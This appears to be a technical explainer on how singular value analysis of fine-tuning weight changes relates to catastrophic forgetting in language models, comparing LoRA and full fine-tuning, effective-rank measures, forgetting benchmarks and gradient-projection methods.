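# Singular value analysis of fine-tuning weight changes and what it shows about forgetting

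## Weight changes, singular values and forgetting

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions or Python code. It usually improves the network on that material, but the network can also lose abilities it had before, including ones the new examples don't involve. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Training changes the numbers in a model's weight matrices, so the cause of the loss has to lie in that change. Singular value analysis splits the matrix of changes into simple pieces ordered by strength, which shows how many pieces make up most of the change and which directions they point in.

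Researchers have used singular value analysis to study which part of the weight change causes forgetting, and their answers differ. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied models tuned through small add-on matrices and traced much of the forgetting to a few strong new directions, which they named intruder dimensions. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) studied models in which all the weights were trained. They recovered most of the lost performance by deleting the many weak directions of the change (the bulk) and keeping the few strong ones (the spikes). Comparing the two results requires some linear algebra and attention to which tests were used to measure forgetting.

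### The weight delta and its singular values

Most of the work in a language model's layers is matrix multiplication: a vector of numbers x comes in and Wx goes out. Call the matrix before fine-tuning W₀ and the matrix afterwards W₁. The weight delta is the difference:

ΔW = W₁ − W₀

The delta has the same shape as the matrix it came from. In a model with seven billion parameters a typical square weight matrix is 4,096 wide, so its delta has about 16.8 million entries, and reading them one at a time reveals very little. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix M as a sum of rank-one pieces:

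M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ, which is its strength. Given an input x, the piece takes the component of x along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds the result to the output along u. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values from largest to smallest.

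The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so σ² divided by that total is a piece's share of the matrix's "energy". The sum of the first k pieces is the best rank-k approximation to M in terms of squared error. This is why many experiments cut off a spectrum at some point and test what remains.

Much of the later evidence depends on the difference between a piece's strength and its effect on the model. Strength depends only on the matrix, while the effect also depends on the vectors that reach the layer. A weak piece can have a large effect if those vectors lie along its input direction, and a strong piece can have none if they never do.

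### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every entry of W₀ change. For large models this is expensive in memory and storage, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. It freezes W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows:

W₁ = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A starts random and B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the pretrained one when training begins. After training, the product of B and A can be added to the frozen weights. The finished model then has ordinary weight matrices, and its delta can be analyzed with the same SVD as a fully fine-tuned model's. For the 4,096-wide matrix, r = 16 means training 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the full count.

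The rank r limits BA to at most r nonzero singular values, whatever the data. The constant α sets the scale of the update. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and did not tune it, because with the Adam optimiser changing α does roughly the same thing as changing the learning rate. They also divided the update by r to reduce the retuning needed when r varies.

The choice of α matters a good deal at high ranks. If α stays at 8, the multiplier α/r is 1 for r = 8 but about 0.01 for r = 768. If α = 2r, a common rule, the multiplier is 2 at every rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the two settings on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, after tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With α = 8, the deltas from the r = 768 adapter had an effective rank (an entropy measure, defined below) consistently below 50. With α = 2r, the effective rank appeared to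 stay above 100, and with full fine-tuning it stayed above 400. Accuracy on the target tasks was about the same under both α settings, but the α = 8 models forgot more. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found a related effect when they tuned Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on code. At r = 256, α = 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate in their sweep. A paper that reports the rank of its adapters but not α therefore omits a setting that affects the spectrum.

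### Decomposing the change, or the weights before and after

Some studies apply the SVD to ΔW, while others apply it to W₀ and W₁ separately and compare the results. Both analyses are called "the spectrum of fine-tuning", but they measure different things.

The SVD of ΔW shows how concentrated the change is and in which directions it acts, but not what was already in those directions. Comparing the SVDs of W₀ and W₁ shows whether the matrix still has the same main axes with the same strengths. Since ΔW is usually small next to W₀, a change that is substantial in its own right can be barely visible in this comparison. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), for example, fine-tuning changed the singular values of the weight matrices by no more than 0.005, and restoring the original values had a negligible effect on performance, so the differences that mattered had to be in the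 singular vectors.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 or −1 for vectors along the same line, and the two signs are equivalent here because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared each of the ten strongest singular vectors of W₁ with every singular vector of W₀. A vector counts as new if even its best match falls below a threshold.

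A direction counts as "new" if it closely resembles none of the output-side singular vectors of W₀. It is still a mixture of them, because they form a complete set of axes, but it can mix so many that none is a close match. Shuttleworth and colleagues calculate that its cosine similarity to the closest one can be as low as 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.016 for n = 4,096. Their algorithm compares only output directions, so an update that kept every output direction and strength but changed which inputs trigger them would get a perfect score.

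Comparing singular vectors can also produce false alarms. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) notes that when two singular values are equal, their individual singular vectors are not unique. The vectors also become more sensitive to changes in the matrix as the gap between the values shrinks. For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix has 5.00 and 4.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the two zeros change to 0.05. This changes the matrix by only about 1% of its size and leaves the plane spanned by the two singular vectors unchanged, but they both turn by about 42 degrees and the best cosine match drops to 0.74.

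*VeFA* (2025) similarly objects that a permutation can lower the cosine between corresponding singular vectors even when the model has forgotten nothing, so it compares whole subspaces instead. Shuttleworth and colleagues search all the old vectors for the best match, which handles vectors that have only swapped places in the order, but not vectors that have mixed with others that have similar singular values. Mixing is least of a concern at the very top of the spectrum, if the leading values are well separated, and most of a concern in the middle, where values are close together.

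### Measures of effective rank

The algebraic rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. For a fully fine-tuned model this is nearly useless, because small random movements in millions of entries make almost every singular value slightly positive. Researchers therefore use some measure of effective rank, meaning how many directions carry most of the matrix. Several are in circulation:

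- The energy count is the number of leading directions needed to reach a fixed share of the summed squares. Biderman and colleagues use 90%. *Behemoth* (2026), a benchmark for removing facts from models trained on synthetic data, uses a cut at 95% of the difference.
- The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square.
- The participation ratio, on squared values, is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares.
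- The entropy effective rank, due to Roy and Vetterli, divides each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ, and then computes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Shuttleworth and colleagues use this one, as does *The Grokked Illusion* (2026).

For example, a matrix with singular values 6, 3, 2 and 1 has squared singular values 36, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to an energy of 50. The top two directions hold 45 of the 50, or 90%. The stable rank is 50/36, the participation ratio is 2,500/1,394, and the shares for the entropy measure are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. The last column of the table adds a tail of 96 singular values of 0.05 each to this matrix, which together hold less than half a percent of the energy.

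| Measure | 6, 3, 2, 1 | Same, plus 96 values of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Participation ratio | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| Energy count, 90% | 2 | 3 |
| Energy count, 95% | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy effective rank | 3.3 | 15.8 |
| Algebraic rank | 4 | 100 |

The first matrix has a "rank" of 1.4, 4 or something between, depending on the definition. The tail makes the disagreement much larger. Stable rank barely changes, while the entropy measure nearly quintuples because it uses the singular values rather than their squares, which gives small values more weight. Computing the entropy on squared values, as some authors do, gives 2.3 for the first matrix. A high entropy effective rank can therefore mean that an update does many things, or that it does a few things and adds a lot of faint noise. This ambiguity is near the center of the dispute over full fine-tuning.

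All these measures depend only on the singular values, so near-ties do not affect them as they affect cosine matching. The results still depend on which matrix is measured, and the following three papers measure different ones, so their results can't be compared directly. *Behemoth* reports that ΔW has an effective rank under 40 after full fine-tuning on a single edited fact, in a model whose matrices have full rank 256. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) applies the entropy measure to the gradients of LoRA adapters and gets a value near 1 whatever the nominal r. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measures the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final vector into scores for each possible next word, and reports that its effective rank did not predict how much a model forgot.

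### How researchers measure forgetting

One way to measure forgetting is by the model's loss, or how poorly it predicts the next word, on text like its pretraining data. Shuttleworth and colleagues did this for RoBERTa on a sample of the four datasets it was trained on, using an equivalent score because RoBERTa fills in blanks. Loss detects small changes and doesn't require labeled answers. But it is an average over words, and few words in ordinary web text require arithmetic or a polite refusal, so a model could lose either skill without the average changing much.

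The other common approach is to test the model on a set of held-out benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues averaged scores on three: HellaSwag (pick the plausible continuation of a scene), WinoGrande (work out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). After long training on coding instructions, the average was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at r = 64. Shuttleworth and colleagues used the same average for their Llama models. All three tests are multiple choice, and Biderman and colleagues scored them from the probabilities the model assigns, so the model never has to write anything. The tests might therefore fail to detect that a model can no longer produce a worked solution.

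Any measure of forgetting also needs a measure of performance on the new task, because a model that has hardly changed will hardly forget. Biderman and colleagues point this out and therefore plot forgetting against learning. Shuttleworth and colleagues instead tuned their RoBERTa models to equal accuracy before comparing them.

Averaging is a more serious problem than it looks. Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on one task at a time and scored it on nine unrelated benchmarks. The table gives their results, in percent, for three of the tasks: Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), WikiQA (choosing answers to factual questions) and MedQA (answering medical exam questions).

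| Benchmark | Before | After Winogrande | After WikiQA | After MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86.4 | 63.1 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0 | 57.1 | 94.2 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 50.6 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 87.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 34.6 | 41.7 | 60.5 | 30.3 |
| Math-500 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 | 75.5 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 84.6 | 81.7 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
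| TriviaQA | 47.7 | 30.1 | 35.9 | 36.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.5 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 75.5 |
| **Mean** | **64.0** | **61.9** | **71.3** | **56.4** |

After fine-tuning on Winogrande, the mean benchmark score falls by only two points, but GSM8K falls by 36. After WikiQA, the mean rises by seven, while TriviaQA and MNLI each lose more than eleven. Abro and Tahir therefore classify each benchmark separately. They count it as damaged or improved if its score moved by at least three points, and they estimate their measurement drift at about one point. Over two models, seven tasks and nine benchmarks, they count 30 damaged results, 55 improved and 41 unchanged. Because there are nearly twice as many gains as losses, an average will tend to hide the losses. Each fine-tuned model comes from a single training run, so the counts don't show how much a second run would differ.

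A benchmark score can also collapse even if the model keeps the ability being tested. When Abro and Tahir tuned the same Qwen model on Winogrande with LoRA, its HellaSwag score fell to 6.1%. HellaSwag offers four options per question, so guessing would get about 25%. A score that far below chance probably means that the model was answering in a form the scorer rejects. Formatting may also have contributed to the 1.1% score on GSM8K, where the scorer looks for an exact number, but the Math-500 score halved, which suggests that formatting was not the only problem there.

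The usual measure of safety behaviour is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests a model declines. It can mislead, because a higher rate may only reflect a model that refuses more in general. This happened to Qwen after WikiQA tuning. Its refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, rose from 97% to 100%, while its wrongful refusals on XSTest, whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. Abro and Tahir report both rates and a graded score for how harmful the answers are, using other language models as judges. Small differences deserve little weight, because their table gives the same untuned Qwen model HarmBench refusal rates of 95%, 96% and 97% in three different rows.

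## What the rank of an update can and cannot imply

A rank-one update can do more damage than an update of the same size whose rank is in the thousands, or it can do none. For a single layer, a short formula gives the update's exact effect on anything the model handled before fine-tuning.

### How much an update changes a layer's outputs

Let x be a vector that reaches the layer while the model processes old material. The second-moment matrix C is the average of xxᵀ over all such vectors. For a direction v of length one, vᵀCv is the average squared component of the old inputs along v. It is large for directions that old material uses heavily and zero for directions it never uses. With s₁, s₂, … as the singular values of ΔW, the change in the layer's output follows in three lines:

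ΔWx = Σ sᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ

‖ΔWx‖² = Σ sᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)²

average of ‖ΔWx‖² = Σ sᵢ² vᵢᵀCvᵢ

The first line applies the SVD of ΔW to x. In the second, the cross terms vanish because the output directions uᵢ are orthonormal. The third averages over old inputs. The spectrum of ΔW gives the factors sᵢ², but vᵢᵀCvᵢ depends on the old data, so the spectrum alone cannot determine the total.

For example, suppose a layer takes ten-dimensional inputs, and the old inputs all lie along the first axis with a mean square of 1. Compare three updates whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is 3, so that their squared singular values add up to 9:

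| Update | Rank | Mean squared change in old outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, along the first axis | 1 | 9 |
| One direction, along any other axis | 1 | 0 |
| Ten equally strong directions | 10 | 0.9 |

In the last row, each squared singular value is 0.9, and the squared components of the ten input directions along the first axis always sum to 1. The two rank-one updates are the worst and best possible cases for an update of this size.

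A rank-one update in a random direction also changes the outputs by 0.9 on average, but half of all directions give less than about 0.47 and roughly 1.5% give more than 4.5. Concentrating an update in one direction therefore makes the damage less predictable without changing its average size. If the old inputs were spread evenly over all ten axes, every update of norm 3 would change the outputs by 0.9, whatever its rank.

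The formula also allows weak directions to cause all the damage. Suppose an update has a squared singular value of 8.1 along the second axis and 0.9 along the first. The strong piece has 90% of the update's energy but no effect on old outputs, so deleting the weak piece would fully restore them. If the two pieces swap axes, the strong one causes all the damage. The formula is therefore consistent with both Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding about a few strong directions and Abro and Tahir's finding about many weak ones. Determining which applies to a given model requires measurements on old data.

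### Where the input directions come from

Training doesn't choose directions at random. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the fact that a layer's gradient on one example is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal that comes back from the next layer. A plain gradient step on that example therefore has x as its only input direction. A batch adds up several such steps, so the input directions of the total are combinations of the new task's inputs. (The Adam optimiser rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its updates can leave this span.)

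How much fine-tuning disturbs old outputs should then depend on how much the new inputs overlap with the old ones and how large the errors δ are. If the model already gives the right answers on the new task, the errors are close to zero and the weights hardly move.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, turned this into an explicit theory. They used the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights, and defined forgetting as the squared change in predictions on old inputs. Their expression for that change multiplies three factors:

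- how strongly the old data varies along each of its own main directions
- an overlap matrix that compares the main directions of the old and new data
- the part of the new task that the model has yet to learn

The singular values of the overlap matrix are the cosines of the principal angles between the two sets of data. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Doan and colleagues derived an upper bound on forgetting that grows with these cosines and concluded that the risk of forgetting rises as tasks become more aligned.

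*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko et al., 2022) studies linear regression with more weights than the data can determine, trained to a perfect fit on each task in turn. It assumes that some single set of weights fits every task. Under these conditions, learning a new task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. For two tasks seen once each, the paper proves that the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle between the two tasks is 0° or 90°.

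At 90° the new update never acts on the old inputs. At 0° the first task has already taught the model what the second requires along the shared direction. Forgetting peaks between these extremes. With a single angle θ between the tasks, the worst-case squared error, averaged over the two tasks, is

½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ)

This equals 0.125 at 45° but about 0.015 at 10° or 80°. Evron and colleagues note that earlier neural network experiments also found little forgetting between tasks that were very similar or very different.

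They attribute the disagreement with Doan and colleagues to a loose upper bound. The bound multiplies the overlap by the size of what remains to be learned as if the two were unrelated, but a well-aligned first task can leave little to learn. Doan and colleagues' exact expression accounts for this, since it gives zero forgetting when nothing remains to be learned.

Aligned tasks are harmless only if one set of weights can fit both. If the new task requires different answers to the same inputs, aligned tasks are the worst case, because the model can't learn the new answers without losing the old ones. Fine-tuning a model to comply with requests it used to refuse creates this conflict. So overlap between old and new inputs doesn't by itself show whether old behaviour will survive.

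Forgetting also depends on how many times the learner sees each task. If training alternates between two tasks, the most damaging angle shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. After ten rounds it is about 13°, but the worst-case error is then below 0.01. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences of many tasks, each seen only once, in which every task closely resembles the one before it, yet the learner ends up forgetting almost everything. They also proved that if the tasks are repeated in a cycle or in random order, the worst-case error falls towards zero as training continues.

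### Projecting updates away from old inputs

By the output formula, we can prevent forgetting in a single linear layer by allowing only updates whose input directions are perpendicular to every old input. Then every vᵢᵀCvᵢ is zero, and (W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x for every old x, whatever the size or rank of the update. The allowed directions form the null space of C.

Saha and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called Gradient Projection Memory (GPM). After the network learns a task, they run a sample of the task's examples through it and apply the SVD to the inputs of each layer. They store the leading directions, enough to cover a chosen share of the inputs' energy, in a matrix M. On the next task they replace each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ, which removes the part that acts on the stored directions. After each task they add any important new directions to M.

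Raising the share of old-input energy that M covers protects old outputs better but leaves fewer directions for learning. If M covers 95% of the energy of old inputs whose total mean square is 1, an update of norm 3 confined to the remaining directions can cause a mean squared change in their outputs of at most 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. Saha and colleagues measured ΔWx on old inputs in an image classifier and found that it clustered more tightly around zero as they raised the share.

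Their method largely prevented forgetting but somewhat limited learning. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks. After all ten, average accuracy was 72.5%, with no measurable loss on earlier tasks, while a network trained on all the tasks together reached 79.6%. In another experiment, five dissimilar image datasets used up 78% of the available gradient space. Once all of it is used, the network can't learn anything more without disturbing what it has already learned.

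Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* that exact protection extends to a deep nonlinear network if it holds at every layer and every training step. The first layer receives the raw data, which doesn't change, so protection keeps its outputs on old examples the same. After the nonlinear function, the second layer therefore receives the same inputs as before, and the argument repeats up to the final output.

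In practice the protection is only approximate, mainly because real inputs usually have at least a small component in every direction, so an exact null space rarely exists. Wang and colleagues therefore use the directions whose singular values in C are at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, a multiple of 50 gave directions whose singular values made up less than 5% of the total in every layer. Widening the allowed space increased forgetting. On a sequence of 25 image tasks, raising the multiple from 10 to 50 increased the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 6.1 to 11.6 points.

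Small errors can also build up from layer to layer. If the first layer's outputs shift slightly, the second layer's inputs may lie outside its protected directions, and its update can then act on them. Old examples missing from the stored sample may also have components in unprotected directions. Parameters that don't multiply an input vector in this way need separate treatment. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used a penalty to limit changes to their network's normalisation parameters.

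### Effects outside the layer

A layer's outputs on old material can change even if its own weights stay fixed. If h₀ is the layer's input before fine-tuning and h₁ = h₀ + Δh is its input afterwards, then

W₁h₁ − W₀h₀ = ΔWh₀ + W₀Δh + ΔWΔh

The change in a layer's output has three terms, and the output-change formula covers only the first, the update acting on the old input. The second is the old weights acting on the shift in the input caused by earlier layers, and the third is the update acting on that shift. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, use this decomposition to argue that constraining weight updates alone can't guarantee that a language model's behaviour stays the same. They drop the third term as second-order, which is reasonable only while the update and the input shift are both small.

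Their argument is compatible with Wang and colleagues' proof. If training protects every earlier layer exactly, Δh is zero and the second and third terms vanish. Δh can be large if training protects only some matrices, or protects them only approximately. Peng and colleagues project the updates for the output matrices of the model's feed-forward blocks, and separately penalize changes in the model's internal activations.

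Later operations determine whether a change in one layer's output affects the network's output. The ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input moves from −5 to −2, its output stays at 0, but if its input moves from −1 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2. The formula counts these two changes equally because both inputs moved by 3. Later weight matrices also amplify some directions and suppress others, so the output directions uᵢ matter for the whole network even though they dropped out of the formula for one layer.

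Changes to different matrices can also cancel, which separate spectra for each update would not show. For example, a network with two layers and a single weight of 1 in each multiplies its input by 1 × 1. Raising the first weight to 1.1 or lowering the second to 0.9 alone changes the output by 10%, but making both changes gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, a change of only 1%.

One way to account for these effects is to use the gradient of the network's final output, which includes later layers, nonlinearities and interactions to first order. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) store these gradients for a sample of old examples and make each new update perpendicular to them. They use gradients of the output rather than the loss because the loss gradient is close to zero on examples the network already fits well, so it carries little information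 about what to protect.

This protection holds only near the weights the network had after the old task, because the stored gradients were computed there. In the two-weight network, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount is perpendicular to the output gradient. Changing each weight by 0.1 lowers the output by 1%, but changing each by 0.5 lowers it by 25%, to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates weakened their method.

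In one test of orthogonal gradient descent, a network learned five versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Its accuracy on the first version was then 79.5%, against 60.6% with ordinary training and 93.2% when the network could also train on all the earlier tasks' data. Saha and colleagues compared orthogonal gradient descent with GPM, another projection method, on ten such tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 14 points with orthogonal gradient descent and 3 points with GPM, which also used about 400 times less memory.

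All these methods need examples of the old material or a summary computed from them. When neither is available, some researchers use the SVD of the pretrained weights instead. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) confines updates to directions where the current weights have little energy, and *OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2026) preserves the strongest singular directions of W₀ exactly. There is some reason to expect this to help, because gradient training builds weights out of the training inputs, so the strong input directions of W₀ may well be ones that old material uses. But the output formula contains C, not W₀. If old inputs also have components along weak directions of W₀, an update can preserve every strong direction and still change the model's outputs on those inputs.

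## Measured spectra of full fine-tuning

The original case for LoRA relied partly on the belief that fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in only a few directions. This belief came from two papers, neither of which decomposed the weight change of a fully fine-tuned model. Other researchers who did so counted hundreds or thousands of directions. Interpreting those counts requires comparing them with the same count for pure noise.

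### The low-rank hypothesis

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few trainable numbers are enough to fine-tune a model. They froze the model, drew a fixed random projection from d numbers to all of its weights, and trained only those d numbers. They searched for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers. On QQP, a similar task with about a hundred times more training examples, it needed 774. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. Larger models and models with more pretraining generally needed fewer numbers.

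The 90% target is lenient. If full fine-tuning gets 85% on a yes-or-no task, the target is 76.5%, and a coin flip gets 50%. A bigger problem for the low-rank belief is that d counts trainable numbers, not the rank of the weight change. The random projection spreads each of the d numbers over every weight in the model, so even one trainable number would generally give each matrix a full-rank change.

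These results inspired Hu and colleagues to propose a different hypothesis, that the change to each matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". They tested it by training LoRA adapters of different ranks r on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With adapters on two of the four attention matrices, raising r from 1 to 64 only changed the score from 73.4% to 73.5% on WikiSQL (turning questions into database queries) and from 91.3% to 91.4% on MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). When they compared the directions learned by an r = 8 adapter and an r = 64 adapter, only the strongest overlapped substantially, and they suspected that the rest were mostly noise.

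"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also reports that the adapters mostly did not reinforce the principal directions of the pretrained matrix. In one layer, the r = 4 update had a norm of 6.91, while the pretrained matrix had a norm of only 0.32 along the same directions. The update therefore amplified directions that were already present but weak in the pretrained matrix by a factor of about 21.

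All of these deltas came from LoRA training, which caps their rank at r, so they can't show what full fine-tuning does. Hu and colleagues also doubted that a small r would work for every task, giving the example of a task in a different language from the pretraining text. Later papers have been less careful, and *MAP* (2025), for instance, describes low intrinsic rank as an observation about fine-tuning updates.

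Training can produce a high-rank update even when a low-rank one would be enough. Suppose a new task only requires a layer's output on one input x to change by y. The rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² does this, but so does that matrix plus any other matrix that sends x to zero, whatever its rank. The loss on the new task is the same for all of them, so the optimiser, the noise in the batches and the length of training determine which one the model ends up with. The synthetic-data experiments in *Behemoth* are consistent with this. In one setting, training fewer of the model's blocks lowered the effective rank of the changes, in some cases by a factor of 10, but the edits to the model's facts were much the same. *Behemoth* concludes that the measured rank of a full update is a poor guide to choosing r.

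### High-rank updates in code training

Biderman and colleagues tested the hypothesis on harder material. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens (word pieces) of either Python code or mathematical web pages. In separate runs, they trained it on question-and-answer sets, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths. They decomposed the deltas only for the Python pretraining, at eight checkpoints, and counted the directions needed to capture 90% of each delta's energy.

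At the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the counts were already 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks, and they grew with further training. They were higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices, and higher in middle layers than in the first and last ones. The delta for one 4,096-wide attention matrix in layer 26 needed more than 1,500 directions.

Biderman and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out low-rank solutions, only that full fine-tuning doesn't typically find them. Their results on code instructions seem to include an example. LoRA with r = 256 solved 49.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, after four passes through the data. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. At those points, the average on the three general benchmarks was 0.631 for LoRA and 0.446 for full fine-tuning. So a solution of rank 256 or less matched full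 fine-tuning on the new task with much less forgetting. LoRA with r = 256 didn't match full fine-tuning on the 20 billion tokens of Python, where it reached only 22.4%, compared with 26.3%.

The gap in forgetting also varies a lot between datasets. The table gives the general benchmark average at the end of each kind of training, where a lower score means more forgetting:

| Training material | LoRA, r = 16 | LoRA, r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
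|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 0.635 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Maths web pages, 20 billion tokens | 0.637 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Code instructions, 16 passes | 0.609 | 0.517 | 0.414 |
| Maths instructions, 16 passes | 0.596 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

On both maths datasets, full fine-tuning forgot about as much as LoRA with r = 256. On the web pages it also learned more, scoring 29.3% on GSM8K against 20.2% for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues note that these pages contain a lot of ordinary English, which makes them closer to the original pretraining data than Python is. They also trained on a broad mixture of instructions. After two passes, full fine-tuning had the best general average (0.660, against 0.649 to 0.653 for LoRA), but after six it had the worst.

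The Python checkpoints give only weak support for the idea that full fine-tuning forgets more because its updates have higher rank. Rank and forgetting both increased over training, but at 0.25 billion tokens, when the rank was already far above LoRA's, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.625 and the LoRA models about 0.645. The fully fine-tuned model still scored 0.625 at 1 billion tokens, and most of the drop in its score came after 2 billion, so a high-rank update can evidently occur with only mild forgetting. The maths runs might have been a better test, because there full fine-tuning forgot little more than LoRA, but Biderman and colleagues did not publish spectra for them. Those updates may have had a lower rank, or they may have had the same rank and acted on directions that the model rarely uses for old material.

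### Comparing an update with noise

Biderman and colleagues caution that adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to a matrix produces spectra similar to the ones they measured. They demonstrated this with two random 1,000-wide matrices instead of real weights, but it also holds for larger matrices. According to random-matrix theory, it takes about 51% of the directions in a large square matrix of pure Gaussian noise to reach 90% of its energy. For a 4,096-wide matrix that is about 2,090 directions, not far from the 1,500 or more in the layer 26 delta, so a count in the thousands could come mostly from noise.

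Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, applied several measures to the same updates and to noise. The main example is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, after full fine-tuning on 10,000 instruction examples. The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of that model. The table gives each measure as a percentage of the highest possible rank, averaged over 168 matrices:

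| Measure | Update | Noise | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| Energy count, 90% | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

The update looks nearly indistinguishable from noise in the first row, but far more concentrated in the last. Both results are correct, because the update has a few strong directions, to which stable rank is sensitive, and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, but the weak directions together still hold most of it. Altaf found spectra with the same general shape in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters.

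The first two measures are easy to overinterpret without a noise baseline. *F-Adapter* (2025) describes full fine-tuning of a one-billion-parameter physics simulation model as intrinsically high-rank because, on average, 226 to 246 of 256 singular values (88% to 96%) exceeded 1% of the largest. For noise, the share would be close to 100%. *BoHA* (2025) reports an entropy effective rank of about 2,130 for a full update of Llama-3.2-3B, which is also hard to interpret until someone computes the same measure for noise of the same shape.

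An update that is more concentrated than noise doesn't necessarily contain anything useful, either. Altaf fine-tuned the same model on Wikipedia articles with the words of each article shuffled, which preserves word frequencies but destroys the sentences. The resulting updates were the most concentrated in the study, with 9% of the energy in the strongest direction, compared with around 4% for instruction data, normal Wikipedia text and Python code.

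### Changes in the spectrum of the weights

In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on Commonsense170K, a collection of reasoning questions, and plotted the singular values of W before and after fine-tuning for matrices from randomly chosen layers. The two curves nearly coincided, except that fine-tuning had raised the largest values. From this, the researchers inferred that new knowledge goes into a low-dimensional subspace, which seems to contradict Biderman and colleagues' conclusion.

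The two sets of measurements are compatible, because Biderman and colleagues counted the directions of ΔW and Si and colleagues compared the singular values of W₀ and W₁. For a small update, the i-th singular value of W changes by approximately

uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th singular vectors of W₀. For a 4,096-wide matrix, this formula uses 4,096 numbers, one for each singular value. Describing ΔW completely in the same axes takes 16.8 million. The remaining numbers mostly turn the singular vectors and barely affect the values. In addition, no singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, a result known as Weyl's inequality.

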